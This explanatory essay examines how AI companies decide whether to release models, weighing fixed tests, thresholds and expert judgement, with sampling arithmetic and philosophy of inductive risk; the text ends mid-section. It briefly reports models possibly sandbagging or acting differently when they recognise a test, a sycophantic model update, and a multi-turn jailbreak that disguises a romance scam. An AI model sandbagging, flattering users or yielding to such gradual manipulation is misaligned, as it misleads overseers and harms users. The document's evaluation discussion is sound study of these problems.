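# Fixed tests and expert judgement in deciding whether to release an AI system

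## The release decision and the criteria that could settle it

The release decision is a company's choice of whether to make an AI system available to users, hold it back, or release it with limits. The people who make this decision rely largely on evaluations. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* describes researchers giving a system questions or scenarios and analysing its responses, some to learn what it can do and others to catch bad behaviour. No set of tests covers every use that people will later find for a system, so someone also has to decide when the evidence is good enough. Some people want a test written down in advance to settle this, because a company with a launch date can persuade itself that weak evidence is enough. Others want experts to weigh all the evidence, including results from unplanned probing, because a test written in advance can miss whatever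 is new about a system.

Statements from AI companies in late 2026 make the question pressing. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, wrote in *How we measure alignment* that it cannot put a model into every possible environment, and that newer models may easily recognise that a test is artificial even if it looked realistic to earlier models. Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* quotes Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, as saying that "a safety claim is only as sound as the eval [evaluation] behind it".

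### What a company decides, and who decides it

A release decision usually has one of four outcomes. The company can release the system in full, as OpenAI did in November 2026 with GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, which OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presented as models for professional and everyday work. It can limit access, as OpenAI did with GPT-6 Cyber, a model that finds and exploits security flaws. According to Business Today's *An AI model that can hack?*, GPT-6 Cyber went first to selected cybersecurity partners, enterprise security teams and trusted defenders. The company can also delay release. PhoneArena's *ChatGPT creator's next big thing is stuck in limbo* reported that in July 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, postponed a model that anyone would be able to download, saying that the company needed time for more safety tests and did not know how much. Finally,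 the company can decide not to release the system.

The last two outcomes are hard to tell apart. In September 2026 OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* describes a choice not to release it, while Beaumont's (2026) *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns* describes a delay. Both quote Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, who said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". A delay without a date becomes a refusal if the company moves on to the next model. OpenAI seems to have done so, since its November launch post compares GPT-6.2 Astra with GPT-6 Astra, the version before the one it held back.

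A company can also slow down well before a release decision. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a six-week delay. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) describes it as a release delay. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports two measures, a pause in the general release of new advanced models and a six-week postponement of early training for the next one. The difference matters because a company can use a model internally for months before any customer sees it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* treats research, internal deployment and external deployment as separate stages with different protections. In these terms, the release decision is the decision to move to external deployment.

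Several bodies share that decision at OpenAI. Under the company's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), its policy on capabilities that could cause severe harm, an internal group of leaders called the Safety Advisory Group recommends what safeguards a model needs. OpenAI's leadership approves or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the result. The policy defines two levels of dangerous capability (High and Critical) in three areas, which are biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI commits to "sufficiently minimize" the risk from a model at the High level before deploying it. For a model at the Critical level, the same commitment applies during development, whether or not the company plans a release. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reported in August 2026 that OpenAI was rewriting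 the policy, so these terms may change.

Anthropic's equivalent is its Responsible Scaling Policy. The commentator thezvi writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that version 3.0 lets senior executives, the board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust veto big advances in capability.

Outside testers supply evidence, but the developer decides whether to release the system and may give them little time to test it. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models can do in biology, agreed with OpenAI on five business days with Astra before its public release but received four, according to NPR. According to a voluntary standard among evaluators, an independent evaluation often needs 20 business days or more. The company therefore controls both the decision and much of the evidence for it. This raises the problem of accountability, meaning the duty of a decision-maker to explain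 a decision to someone who can question it, judge it and impose consequences.

### Two ways to get it wrong

A company makes a wrong release when it releases a system it should have held back, and a wrong hold when it holds back a system it should have released. Both terms describe how the decision turned out. Neither implies carelessness, since a company can test thoroughly and reason well but still make a wrong release because its evidence was incomplete. Philosophers of science use the term "inductive risk" for the risk of error in accepting or rejecting a hypothesis on incomplete evidence. Here the hypothesis is that the system is safe enough to release. A company makes a wrong release if it accepts this hypothesis when it is false, and a wrong hold if it rejects it when it is true.

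The harm from a wrong release depends partly on whether the company can undo it. In April 2025, OpenAI released a GPT-4o update that made the model flatter its users, and withdrew it within days. It could not have recalled the downloadable model that it delayed that July once people had it. Rambler's *OpenAI снова отложила выпуск своей открытой модели ИИ* reported that Altman gave this as his reason for caution.

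Holding back a system also has disadvantages. Amodei wrote of "costly delays" to Anthropic's launches, according to Scripps News. Users go without whatever the system would have done for them. For example, Jain told CBS News that GPT-6.1 Astra was less prone than earlier models to giving up lazily when a task became difficult, and that there was a trade-off between preventing this and keeping a model within its authorised scope. These disadvantages exist even when holding back is justified, and they result from an error only if the system was in fact safe enough to release.

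Wrong releases are also easier to notice than wrong holds. Users run into the failures of a released system, and some of them complain in public. Nobody outside the company uses a system that is held back, so a wrong hold leaves little evidence that it was wrong. For example, no outsider can now say whether holding back GPT-6.1 Astra was a mistake. A record of past release decisions will therefore tend to show a larger share of the wrong releases than of the wrong holds, and anyone using it to compare methods has to allow for that.

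Limited access and delay are partly ways to reduce the harm from either error. When OpenAI gives a hacking model to defenders first, they can start repairing software while most would-be attackers still lack the model. A delay can produce more evidence if the company uses the time to collect it.

### Fixed tests, open-ended tests and judgement

In a fixed test method, the company writes down the tasks, procedure, scoring, threshold and consequence before it tests the system. The threshold is the score or level of risk at which the decision changes. Suppose a company writes 400 requests for help breaking into computer networks. It will put each request to the model once, and two security specialists will grade the answers by a written scheme. The company will release the model unless more than four answers give usable help, so the grades alone determine the decision.

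Much of what companies call fixed testing falls short of a release rule. OpenAI describes its evals as a fixed set of tasks or environments in which it assesses responses against defined criteria. That covers the tasks and the scoring, but a release rule also needs a threshold and a consequence. Business Today reports that GPT-6 Cyber stayed within its permitted bounds 99.93% of the time on a test named ExploitGym Honeypot, a large improvement on its predecessor's 94.49%. The model would pass if the threshold were 99.9% and fail if it were 99.99%, and the score is no basis for choosing between those thresholds.

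Even with a threshold in place, a test can measure the wrong thing. Validity is the degree to which a test result supports the conclusion drawn from it. Ryan reports Anthropic's example of a test that counts refusals in conversations about suicide. A model that refuses every such question gets an excellent score but fails a person in crisis, so the score is poor evidence that the model is safe for that person to talk to.

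Companies would particularly like to be able to rule out dangerous capabilities, but a test cannot support that conclusion once it is saturated, meaning that systems score so high that it no longer tells them apart. GPT-6 Cyber completed 95% of its assigned tasks on a test of attacks against business software, which leaves that test little room to separate it from anything stronger. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that, on preliminary results, it "cannot rule out" the Critical level for Astra, as Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reported. OpenAI no longer had grounds to say that Astra was not at that level, but it had not yet shown that it was. After more evaluations, it concluded in *Path to Astra* on 1 September that Astra was at the Critical level.

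Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, also weakens a test's validity, because the model may behave differently. According to Kumari, in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, Anthropic's 2026 Risk Report raises the possibility that a model could deliberately underperform on a test of dangerous capabilities. If it did, a low score would be weak evidence that the model lacks those capabilities.

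In open-ended testing, testers have no fixed list of tasks and choose each step based on the result of the last. Red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to get past a model's safeguards, often works this way. Business Standard recounts an example from Anthropic's research in which a user seeks help with a romance scam by presenting the plan, little by little, as an attempt to find a financially secure partner for a recently widowed relative. Each question looks harmless, and the purpose is clear only from the whole conversation. A tester who can rephrase after every answer may find a failure that single questions from a fixed list would not reveal. OpenAI also uses AI agents for adversarial probing, alongside fixed evals and observation of models in use.

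Expert judgement is a conclusion that qualified people reach by weighing evidence, without a rule that dictates the result. For example, CyberScoop quotes Amodei as saying that Anthropic could extend its delay "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January", a criterion that nobody can apply by reading off a score. Experts can make their reasoning easier to inspect by writing a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

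Open-ended testing is a way of getting evidence, and expert judgement is a way of drawing a conclusion from evidence. A company can use either without the other, though people often speak of them as one thing.

### Three questions that come apart

Arguments about "fixed tests against judgement" usually run three questions together:

1. Does the company use one method or several?
2. Does it fix them before or after it sees the results?
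3. Does a rule or a person turn the results into a decision?

Deciding whether to release an AI system involves three choices that can be combined in different ways: how many methods to use, whether to fix them beforehand or adjust them along the way, and whether a rule or a committee makes the final decision. People who ask for a fixed test tend to imagine a single method chosen beforehand and a rule, while those who ask for judgement tend to imagine a committee and many methods that change along the way.

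A company could choose three tests in advance, for hacking, biology and staying within authorised limits, set a threshold for each, and release the model only if it passes all three. No judgement would then enter after testing begins, even though the company uses several methods. Another company could run a single hacking test, with tasks and scoring fixed in advance but no threshold, and give the score to its board, which decides whether to release the model. The board might release it at 3% and hold it at 4%, or the reverse, depending on other facts about the model.

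Whether the test is chosen before the results are seen is a separate question. A company could run ten versions of the same test, look at the results, pick one version and then apply its pass mark to the letter. It would appear to have followed a strict rule on a single test, when it could have chosen the result. According to Ryan, Anthropic warns that results can shift with details as small as whether the questions are multiple-choice and how the answer options are arranged. If so, ten versions could easily include one that passes.

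A company can also fix one part of a method and leave another open. In the simulated conversations that Anthropic recommends, a second AI model plays the user and responds to the tested model's latest answer, so the conversation can go differently each time. But the grading follows a strict rule. Business Standard reports that a model fails if it gives one inappropriate response at any point.

### Four positions

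With the three questions apart, it is easier to say what people disagree about. Four positions cover most of the ground.

1. One pre-specified test decides alone. The company releases the system if it passes and holds it back if it fails.
2. Passing fixed tests is necessary but not sufficient. A failure blocks release, and after a pass people still have to agree that the system is safe enough.
3. Tests inform a judgement that is free to depart from them. The company may fix its tests in advance, but the people who decide may release after a failure or hold after a pass.
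4. No method should be fixed. Evaluators choose and change their methods as they learn about the system, because any list drawn up beforehand could shut out evidence that ought to count.

The positions differ most clearly over overrides, which are decisions by authorised people to depart from the test rule. The first position forbids them. The second lets experts stop a release that the tests would have permitted but not release a system that failed, so they can prevent some wrong releases but cannot correct a wrong hold. Under the third, experts can correct or introduce either kind of error. The fourth has no standing rule to override, which makes it harder for an outsider to say afterwards that the company broke one.

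OpenAI's practice seems to fit the second position and much of the third. Its thresholds are described in words, so people have to judge from the test results whether a model meets them. The Critical threshold for cybersecurity, for example, includes developing working exploits for previously unknown flaws "in many hardened real-world critical systems" without human intervention. OpenAI can still release a model that crosses a threshold. According to the GPT-6.2 system card, the safety document published with the models, as quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI "determined" that both models met the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. It released them with what it called its strongest safeguards yet. The policy blocks a release if the safeguards are found to be insufficient, which is also a matter of judgement.

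Anthropic is closer to the third position, at least on thezvi's reading. He thinks version 3.0 of its policy is designed around flexibility and a "strong argument", and since Anthropic can change the text at any time, he concludes that the policy depends on trust in the company.

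## How a fixed test produces a decision, and where its threshold comes from

Three of the four positions give fixed tests some part in a release decision. A company that designs such a test has to choose what to measure, which tasks to set, how hard to push the model, how to score its answers, where to put the threshold, and what to do when a model crosses it. A poor choice on any of these can lead the company to wrongly release or hold back a model, even if it makes the other choices carefully.

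### From a model to a verdict

Companies cannot observe the harm from a system that nobody uses yet, so they measure a proxy for it. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report by an association of AI developers, describes three common ways to do this. A company worried that its model could help someone make a biological weapon can compare the model's scores on biology questions with those of an older model it considers safe. It can pick a skill that experts think most would-be attackers lack, such as laboratory technique, and test whether the model can supply it. Or it can ask novices to work through a simulation of the main steps of an attack, some with the model and some without, and compare how often they succeed. The simulation comes closest to the actual harm, but it takes many people and a lot of time. Comparing scores is quick, but a low score is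 reassuring only if the questions reflect the danger and the older model was in fact safe.

A company that tests its model with 400 hacking requests uses them as a sample of the millions that users might make. To choose the requests, the company needs a theory of how an attack would happen, and that theory can be wrong. The Frontier Model Forum gives the example of experts who agree that attackers mostly lack ideas for new biological threats. A model that is bad at producing such ideas would pass a test based on that view, but it might still help an attacker in a way that nobody tested.

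Testers then try to get the model's best performance, a step called elicitation. A model that refuses to answer may still have the knowledge, and an attacker may find a way around the refusal. Developers therefore test versions of their models with weaker refusals, and sometimes train these versions further in the dangerous skill. They also give the model tools and try different prompts. The report suggests matching this effort to what realistic attackers could manage. That is hard to predict because people outside the company keep finding better techniques after a release. A company can allow for this by leaving a margin, or by treating its results as valid only for a limited time.

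Scoring rules can change a test's result a great deal. Suppose a model succeeds at every hacking task once in ten attempts. Its score is 10% if the company counts successful attempts, and 100% if it counts tasks that the model solved at least once. The second figure is more relevant if an attacker can try again. Similarly, a model will beat human experts more easily if the experts had an hour and no internet access than if they had a week and a library. Testers also need to check whether the model had seen the answers in training, and whether a low score reflects inability, refusal or deliberate underperformance.

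Developers reach a decision by comparing the test score with a threshold. For biological and chemical weapons, some base the threshold on the performance of human experts. If a novice using the model does much worse than an expert on the key technical tasks, they take this as evidence that the model has not removed the obstacle to making these weapons. The report states that this reasoning assumes the risk becomes unacceptable only as people approach expert level. Where there is little direct evidence, developers ask specialists for a judgement and add a safety margin. For example, if the specialists think a score of 60% would be dangerous, the company might act at 50% to allow for measurement error and later improvements in elicitation.

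### If-then commitments

In AI, the best-known way to tie an action to a test result is the if-then commitment, which the Carnegie Endowment, an American foreign policy think tank, set out in a 2024 primer. The commitment has the form "if a model has capability X, then safeguards Y must be in place", with a promise to delay deployment or development if the safeguards are not ready. Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had each published a framework along these lines by then.

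In the primer's example, the tripwire (the capability that triggers the commitment) is the ability to advise a malicious person so well that they would have a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. If a model has this ability, the developer may deploy it only in ways that reliably prevent a determined person from getting the advice. The developer must also store the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) where a terrorist group would be highly unlikely to obtain them. Safeguards on the public version would not help if the weights leaked, because anyone who had them could train the model to stop refusing. A developer that cannot meet both conditions should not deploy or keep the model.

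The commitment is attractive because people who disagree about when dangerous models will arrive can still agree on what to do if one does, and because it places no burden on models without the capability. It is still some way from a fixed test, because "substantial chance", "reliably fail" and "highly unlikely" each need a number and a way to measure it. The Carnegie Endowment assumes for the sake of the example that the commitment's benefits outweigh its drawbacks, and acknowledges that this depends on which weapons count as catastrophic and how much risk they pose.

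A company whose model crosses the tripwire can usually still release it after showing that its safeguards work. This takes another test with its own tasks, scoring and threshold. A release under an if-then commitment can therefore rest on two fixed tests, one of what the model can do and one of whether users can get it to do so despite the safeguards.

### Capability thresholds and risk thresholds

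The tripwire is a capability threshold because it describes something the model can do. A risk threshold instead limits the probability and severity of harm. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) suggests that one might require that an AI system not raise the likelihood of cybercriminals causing a certain amount of economic damage by more than a certain number of percentage points.

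Other industries have used risk thresholds for decades. In American aviation, a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should occur no more than once in a billion flight-hours. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant-year and broadly acceptable below one in a million. For risks in between, a common rule is that the operator must keep reducing them until the cost of reducing them further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

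Regulators differ enormously over these figures, even though the figures look objective. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the acceptable yearly probability of an accident that kills 1,000 people varied by a factor of 100,000, from one in a million to one in a hundred billion, depending on the industry and country. Some of the difference may come from what each limit covers. American rocket launches once had separate limits for explosive debris, toxic release and blast, each set at 30 in a million. Regulators later replaced them with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three, which allows about the same total risk. A risk threshold therefore means little without a list of the harms it covers and the period over which it applies.

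Risk thresholds have the advantage of addressing what people care about. A capability can be harmless if few people want to misuse it or if society has good defences, so a company that looks only at capabilities may hold back a system unnecessarily. A company that sets each capability threshold separately may also tolerate far more risk from hacking than from biology without noticing. But nobody can yet estimate the risks from AI reliably. Aviation regulators can draw on long records of accidents and a good understanding of how aircraft fail. The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) points out that AI developers have no comparable history, and that companies' policies most often use capability thresholds, largely because capabilities are easier to measure than risks.

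Koessler and colleagues recommend using both risk thresholds and capability thresholds. The company first sets a risk threshold, which is the most risk it will accept. It then works out how a model could lead to harm and at what level of capability the risk would pass that limit, and uses this level as the capability threshold. Day-to-day decisions rest mainly on capability tests. Koessler and colleagues add that neither step should be automatic for now, because risk estimates are too unreliable to be the sole basis for a strict rule. Risk thresholds should therefore inform decisions without determining them.

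Experts seem divided on that last point. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey that researchers from Oxford, the Centre for the Governance of AI and the OECD ran in autumn 2024. They invited 379 experts, of whom 166 took part, and asked them to rate 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). The table gives the mean ratings for the statements most relevant to fixed tests.

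| Statement, in shortened form | Mean rating |
|---|---|
| Outside parties should be able to verify thresholds | 1.56 |
| Conflicts of interest can influence the setting of thresholds | 1.54 |
| A company should scrutinise a system further if it exceeds a risk threshold | 1.49 |
| Risk thresholds should inform deployment decisions | 1.22 |
| Capability thresholds should help determine whether to deploy a system | 0.79 |
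| Thresholds should be numbers or ranges of numbers | 0.62 |
| Exceeding a risk threshold should trigger a strict rule, such as no deployment | 0.00 |
| There should be a single risk threshold for unacceptable risks | −0.67 |
| AI companies alone should set thresholds | −1.43 |

The experts wanted thresholds that outsiders can check and that companies don't set alone, but they were much less keen on letting a threshold determine the decision. The zero for a strict rule probably reflects disagreement more than indifference, because the statement is not among the five that drew the most neutral answers. Schuett and colleagues attribute the lack of support mainly to unreliable risk estimates, so some of these experts might accept a strict rule if the estimates improved. The experts also worried that companies would play down risks to stay under a threshold (1.44).

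The survey is weaker evidence on whether companies should use thresholds at all. It did not ask this directly, and the researchers acknowledge that its 98 statements about thresholds may have suggested that thresholds are desirable. About 70% of the people they invited came from an OECD network of policy experts, so the results may not represent the people who build and test models.

### How much a clean result can show

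Even if everyone accepts a company's threshold, the company still has to show that its model is below it. This is difficult for rare failures.

Suppose that a model has some fixed probability p of failing on any one run, and that testers run it n times without seeing a failure. If the runs are independent, the probability of such a clean result is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find an upper limit for p, statisticians ask how large it could be before a clean result became surprising, by convention an event with a probability below 5%:

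(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p. So the limit is approximately

p = 3/n

After 300 runs without a failure, the testers can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%. If the model then handles ten million requests a day, a 1% failure rate means 100,000 failures a day. To show that the rate is below one in a million, the testers need about three million runs without a failure, and a model right at that limit would still fail ten times a day.

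The 95% means that if the failure rate were 1% or higher, the testers would have had at most a 5% chance of seeing 300 clean runs. This is different from a 95% probability that the failure rate is below 1%.

Most tests permit a few failures, which makes it easier to see that a test can err by passing a model that should fail or failing one that should pass. The company with 400 hacking requests releases its model if four answers or fewer give usable help, which suggests that its limit is a 1% failure rate. The table shows how often models with different true failure rates would pass this test, and how often they would pass if the company allowed no failures.

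| True failure rate | Passes if up to four failures are allowed | Passes if no failures are allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 95% | 13% |
| 1% | 63% | 1.8% |
| 2% | 10% | 0.03% |

Under the original rule, a model that fails twice as often as allowed has a one in ten chance of release. Under the stricter rule, such a model is almost never released, but the company would also hold back 87% of models that fail half as often as allowed. Changing the pass mark makes one error less likely and the other more likely. The company can reduce both at once only by running more tests, and someone still has to decide which error to reduce first.

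The calculation assumes that each test run is a random draw from the requests the model will receive after release. If testers send ten requests 30 times each, they have 300 runs but have learned about only ten requests. Attackers are a bigger problem, because they search for a wording that works and then share it. A failure that occurs once in a million ordinary requests could occur every time for someone who knows how to cause it. The bound also fails if the model behaves differently because it recognises a test. Even three million clean runs would be little evidence about the release if they differed from real use in these ways.

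### Deriving a threshold from gains and losses

A company can use sampling arithmetic to work out how many runs it needs to show that a failure rate is below 1%. But to decide whether 1% is the right limit, it has to compare what it stands to gain with what it stands to lose.

Suppose a sound release gains an amount B, a harmful release loses an amount L, and holding the system back is worth 0. If p is now the probability that the release turns out to be harmful, the expected value of releasing is

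(1 − p) × B − p × L

The company should release the system only if this is greater than zero. Rearranging gives

p < B/(B + L)

If the loss would be 99 times the gain, the threshold is 1/(1 + 99), or 1%. If it would be 999 times the gain, the threshold is 0.1%. Two companies could therefore run the same test on the same model, agree about the result, and still reach opposite decisions because one thinks the potential harm is ten times worse.

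The p in this formula is the probability that the whole release is harmful, whereas the 3/n bound is an upper limit on the failure rate per run. A chatbot that gives a slightly wrong recipe in 1% of its answers may be fine to release, but another model might cause a catastrophe with a single answer. The formula also works for single answers if each failure does about the same damage and B and L are the gain and loss from one answer. It then gives a maximum failure rate, which the 3/n bound converts into a number of runs.

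| Loss from a harmful answer, compared with the gain from a sound one | Highest acceptable failure rate | Clean runs needed to show it |
|---|---|---|
| 99 times | 1% | 300 |
| 999 times | 0.1% | 3,000 |
| 999,999 times | 1 in a million | 3,000,000 |

For severe harms, a test soon needs more runs than people can practically grade. The company then has to either find another kind of evidence or accept that it is releasing the model without having shown that it meets the threshold.

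The threshold also depends on the assumption that holding the system back has zero value. If holding has a cost C, for example because a competitor would take the company's customers, the condition becomes p < (B + C)/(B + L). With L = 99B and C = B, the threshold doubles from 1% to 2%, even though the evidence about the model is the same. If the company would use the delay to gather useful evidence, holding has a positive value and the threshold falls.

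Whose losses are counted matters even more. The company receives much of the gain from a release, while other people may bear most of the harm. Suppose the loss to everyone is 99B but the company would bear only a tenth of it, 9.9B. A company that counted only its own losses could apply the formula correctly and still release the system at any probability of harm below about 9%, instead of 1%. This is one reason Koessler and colleagues regard regulators as the most legitimate people to set risk thresholds.

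Finally, B and L have to be in the same units. Koessler and colleagues describe how maritime regulators did this. The regulators took aviation as an example of a well-run industry, worked out how much benefit it produced for each death it risked, and applied the same ratio to shipping. They estimated the benefit from company revenue, which for AI would leave out a great deal, such as scientific discoveries that never appear in the developer's accounts. The formula is still useful, because people who disagree about a threshold have to say whether they disagree about the probability of harm or its severity. But it takes B and L as given, and no test of the model can supply them.

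### Is setting the threshold a scientific question?

Philosophers of science have argued since the 1950s about whether a scientist can avoid this kind of value judgement. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, gave the classic argument that it is impossible. It runs as follows:

1. Accepting and rejecting hypotheses is part of a scientist's job.
2. No amount of evidence ever completely verifies a hypothesis.
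3. To accept a hypothesis, a scientist therefore has to decide that the evidence is strong enough.
4. How strong it needs to be depends on how serious, ethically, a mistake would be.
5. So scientists make value judgements as part of their job.

Rudner compares the hypothesis that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient with the hypothesis that a batch of belt buckles is free of defects. We would demand much more evidence for the first, because people could die if it is false. Rudner claims that the scientific method therefore cannot reach a conclusion without values. This goes further than the familiar points that scientists have biases and that values influence which problems they study. His opponents could accept both of those points and still reply that values remain outside the method itself.

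The 3/n bound uses a 95% confidence level, but nothing about AI models makes 95% the right number. At 99%, the bound is about 4.6/n, and showing a failure rate below 1% takes about 460 clean runs instead of 300. Rudner quotes a statistics textbook of his day that describes the usual levels as customs without any rigid theoretical justification. A tester who uses 95% out of habit still accepts a risk of error on behalf of the people the model could harm.

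Rudner argued that scientists can't avoid this problem by reporting how probable a hypothesis is and letting someone else decide whether to accept it. In his view, reporting a probability of 0.9 means accepting the hypothesis that the probability is 0.9, which raises the same problem.

Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, agreed that accepting a hypothesis would require a value judgement, but concluded that scientists should therefore not accept hypotheses at all. His example is a batch of polio vaccine that may contain live virus. A doctor wants to know whether to give it to a child, and a vet whether to give it to a pet monkey. The evidence might be good enough for the monkey but not for the child, so if the scientist declares the vaccine safe or unsafe, the verdict will be wrong for one of them. Applying the stricter standard to both would deny the monkey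 a vaccine it should have. Jeffrey argued that the scientist should instead tell the doctor and the vet the probability that the vaccine is safe, so that each can combine it with what is at stake in their own case.

Jeffrey's example applies well to AI. Suppose testers estimate how likely a hacking model is to help with a serious attack. Given the same estimate, the company might reasonably release the model to a few hundred security teams but not to the public, because the potential losses differ. A single verdict of "safe" would hide this difference. Jeffrey's approach suggests that testers should report probabilities and the people responsible for the release should set the thresholds.

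He acknowledged that his view needs a satisfactory theory of how much evidence supports a hypothesis, and that nobody had one. It also fits badly with how scientists talk, since physics textbooks present Maxwell's equations as laws without attaching a probability to each. He counted Rudner's reply about accepting a probability among the most serious objections, and answered that scientists need not "accept" statements about probabilities either. He conceded that the difficulties might be fatal to his own theory, but insisted that they would not save Rudner's.

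For AI, the more immediate problem is a practical one, that testers usually can't give the probability that a release will cause serious harm, which also makes risk thresholds hard to use. They can report that a model failed on 3 of 400 requests, but someone still has to interpret that result. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, accepts that critics were right to object to Rudner's argument but defends his conclusion for scientists who advise policymakers. She argues that these advisers have to make value judgements for practical reasons, partly because of the form in which they have to communicate their results. A tester who must reduce weeks of mixed results to a rating such as "High" seems to be in much the same position.

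The philosopher Isaac Levi objected to a different step. According to *How strong is the argument from inductive risk?*, he thought Rudner had conflated deciding what to believe with deciding how to act. Acting on a hypothesis requires judging the consequences, but believing it need not. I can believe on good evidence that a mushroom is edible and still refuse to feed it to a child. On Levi's view, scientists do have to weigh errors when they decide what to believe, but they can do so by the standards of inquiry, such as the value of reaching the truth, without making moral judgements. Audi (1982), in *On the Moral Neutrality of Scientific Acceptance*, accordingly frames the question as whether accepting a hypothesis requires moral or other non-epistemic judgements, meaning judgements about something other than truth and evidence.

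If Levi is right, Rudner's argument fails as an account of pure science, but it still applies to release decisions because a release is an action. A researcher might believe that a model is safe without having any view on how bad an error would be. The company cannot release the model based on that belief without deciding, at least implicitly, that the remaining risk is worth taking. Jeffrey's objection also leaves a value judgement in the release decision, because he moved that judgement from the scientist to the person who acts on the probability.

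Douglas, in *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science*, argues that the testers' side of the work cannot stay free of such judgements. She extends Rudner's point from the final verdict to scientists' earlier choices, including which methods to use and how to classify what they observe. Each of these choices can be mistaken, and the mistakes can harm people.

Suppose a grader reads an answer that contains half of a working attack. Counting it as usable help makes the company more likely to hold the model wrongly, while not counting it makes a wrong release more likely. When the evidence doesn't settle which is correct, the grader has to choose which error to risk. A tester faces the same kind of choice when deciding whether to spend another week on elicitation. The Frontier Model Forum makes one such judgement openly when it explains that developers may send too many models for further testing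 because missing a dangerous capability is worse than running an unnecessary test. The score that reaches the company's leaders reflects many of these judgements, and the leaders may not know that anyone made them.

*How strong is the argument from inductive risk?* disputes this extension, arguing that Douglas and Torsten Wilholt, another defender of Rudner, have not refuted Jeffrey or Levi. A follower of Jeffrey could say that the grader should record the answer as doubtful and pass the doubt on. This is good advice, and companies could follow it more often by publishing the borderline cases along with the score. But if a fixed test has a pass mark, the final tally still has to count the doubtful answer as a failure or not.

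### Judgement at an earlier date

A fixed test therefore moves judgement to an earlier date. When deciding on release, the company with 400 requests only has to count the failures. It made the difficult decisions months before, when it chose network attacks as the danger, wrote the grading scheme and set the limit at four. The people who wrote the test also decided how many wrong holds they would accept to avoid a wrong release, whether or not they thought of it that way.

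Setting the threshold before testing can still be very useful, because the company does not yet know which answer would suit it. Once it has the score, it has a strong incentive to find a strict threshold unreasonable. Koessler and colleagues count protection against such motivated reasoning among the main benefits of risk thresholds. The Frontier Model Forum similarly warns that without thresholds set in advance, decisions about safety measures may become more ad hoc.

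However, once the threshold is fixed and a company can no longer argue about how much risk is acceptable, it has more reason to argue that the risk is low. It can do so by choosing easier tasks or putting less effort into elicitation, so a threshold fixed in advance offers little protection unless the tasks, elicitation and grading are fixed too. Koessler and colleagues suggest bringing in outside assessors, or splitting a risk into stages and asking different people to estimate each one, so that nobody can easily steer the overall estimate.

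Choosing the limit early also has a drawback, because the model does not exist yet and may have abilities that the people choosing did not anticipate.

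## What a passed test shows about a system in use

Suppose the company with 400 hacking requests chose its limit well, and its new model gives usable help only three times. The model has passed, but the company can conclude that it is safe to release only if four further things are true:

1. The score is accurate.
2. The requests measure what the company cares about, which is whether the model would help someone break into a network.
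3. The model will behave in use as it did in the test.
4. No serious harm lies outside what the company tested.

The test is valid only if all four are true. If each had a 90% chance of being true given that the ones above it were, the chance of all four being true would be 0.9⁴, or about 66%. If one is false, the model may still be safe, but the company has not shown that it is.

### Errors in the score

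In 2026 OpenAI found serious errors in SWE-bench Verified, a widely used test made up of 500 programming problems from open-source projects. For each problem, the model receives a description of a fault and the code that contains it, and writes a repair. Automated checks that the model cannot see then test the repair. SWE-bench Verified measures skill rather than safety, but the Frontier Model Forum lists SWE-bench among the tests that developers use to judge how well a model could act on its own, which matters for release decisions.

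OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that o3, one of the company's models, did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem, and OpenAI concluded that 59.4% had serious flaws. Most often the checks were too narrow. In one problem they required a function name that the description didn't mention, so a working repair that used any other name failed. Other checks were too broad. In one problem they covered three faults, though the description mentioned only one.

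The 59.4% applies only to the problems the auditors examined, which were ones that models often failed. That is still 82 problems, or 16% of the 500. A model that solved all the others would score about 84%, and the best models had already reached 80.9%. A company that planned to add safeguards once a model scored 90% could have released a model that was very good at programming without them, because a model could hardly reach that score through sound work.

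Expert checking had not prevented this. When OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024, three experts reviewed each of 1,699 candidate problems to remove those with such flaws. After the audit, OpenAI recommended a different test, SWE-bench Pro. It then audited that test too, and OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken.

### Choices that a test's name leaves open

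A test with sound tasks can still give very different scores for the same model. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions, all of which people can solve. In September 2026, the foundation that runs it published scores of 62.7% and 99.9% for GPT-6 Astra on the same day.

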